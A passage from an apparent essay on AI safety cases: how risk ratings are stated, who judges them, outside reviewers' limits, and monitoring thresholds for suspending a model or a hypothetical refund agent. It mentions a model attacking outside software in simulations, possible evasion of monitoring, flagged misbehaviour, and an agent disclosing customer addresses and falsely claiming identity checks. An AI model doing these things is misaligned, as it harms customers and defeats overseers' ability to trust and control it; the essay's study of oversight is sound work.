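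Critics objected that Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 was more reassuring than its evidence justified. *GPT-6 Astra* applies the complaint about counts from mundane tasks to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The objection is strong against a claim that a model is well aligned, because a model can behave well in thousands of routine tasks and still act badly in a rare situation that matters more. It is weaker against a claim that the overall risk is low, if the argument also relies on the model's limited abilities and on tested controls. Anthropic therefore needs to state how much each rating depends on the model's good behaviour.

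A description like "very low" also leaves the size of the risk unclear. One reader might take it to mean a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per model, and another one in a million. With ten releases a year, the chance of catastrophe each year would be about 1% for the first reader and one in 100,000 for the second. A precise figure might be impossible to defend, but if Anthropic gave even a wide range, readers would know which of these it meant.

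The change from "very low" to "low" can be a sign of honest assessment, because a company that always gave the same rating would be giving no information. But a rating is a verdict only if someone has said which rating would stop a release. If "low" is acceptable, the company should say in advance whether "moderate" would be, and what further evidence or protection it would then require. Otherwise the risk can rise gradually from one model to the next.

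### Who should decide

The people who built a system should write the case for it because they know it best, but they are badly placed to judge that case because they want their work to be used. At OpenAI, an internal report on safeguards goes to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide. This separates the people who write the case from those who judge it, but the leaders who accept the risk are also responsible for the company's revenue.

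The refund shop has a similar problem. A disclosure would cost the owner money, but it might harm the customer whose address the agent revealed much more. The owner would do well to have someone outside sales, such as the data protection lead, argue the customers' case before she signs.

Outside reviewers can test for failures that the developer didn't think of. OpenAI's test with planted shortcuts found no attacks by Astra, while AISI's simulations found attacks on outside software projects. Outsiders also have no launch date to meet, so they can more easily say that the evidence is inconclusive, as Apollo Research did.

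How much outside experts can find depends on the time and access the developer gives them. According to OpenAI, Apollo couldn't compare Astra's reasoning with Sol's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. AISI did not finish its tests of how easily Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. A statement that outside experts tested a model is therefore of little use unless it includes what they could not test.

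METR and a separate team within Anthropic reviewed the 2025 pilot report. They agreed with its conclusion about the level of risk but questioned some of the argument and evidence. Reviews like these are more informative than a simple endorsement because they show which parts of the case need more work.

Some people would let outside reviewers block a release. Reviewers with no stake in the product may be more objective, but they also lose nothing by keeping a useful system from its users. One option is for reviewers to decide whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, and for someone accountable to the people at risk to decide how much harm is acceptable. For the refund agent, a reviewer could rule that the tests don't yet show a rate below one in 2,000, but would have no special authority to say that one in 2,000 is the right limit.

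### When to withdraw a pass

The refund shop should decide before launch which results would make it withdraw the agent. It can't rely on complaints to find disclosures, because a customer whose address went to a stranger usually won't know. Instead, it could check a random sample of 10,000 conversations a month and suspend the agent if three or more contain a disclosure.

| True rate of disclosures | Chance of suspension in a month |
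|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 2,000 (the limit) | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% |

An agent failing at a tenth of the permitted rate would be suspended needlessly about once in six years. An agent failing at the limit would probably be suspended in the first month, which is reasonable because that rate leaves the shop no margin. To catch a sudden fault sooner, the shop could also check a smaller sample every day under a separate rule.

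Some events should suspend the agent immediately, even if they happen only once. If its login is used to change a customer's bank details, the restriction meant to prevent critical failures has failed. If it falsely claims to have checked someone's identity, the repair didn't remove the cause of the earlier false entry. The approval should also lapse if the supplier replaces the model or the shop adds a permission, because the agent is then no longer the one that passed.

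For a model such as Astra, a confirmed level 4 flag would be the clearest reason to reopen the decision, since the 54,218 replayed tasks produced none. A rate of level 3 flags above 0.088% in similar work would also suggest the forecast was too optimistic. The developer would have to allow for changes in the monitor, because a more sensitive monitor will flag more misbehaviour even if the model hasn't changed.

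Suspending a system is practical only if something can take its place. If the refund shop dismisses its clerks a week after launch, it will be tempted to explain away a bad month because nobody else can answer the customers. It should keep enough staff to handle urgent requests, and a previous version it can restore within an hour. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also restrict or withdraw it, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall the copies, so it needs stronger evidence before release.
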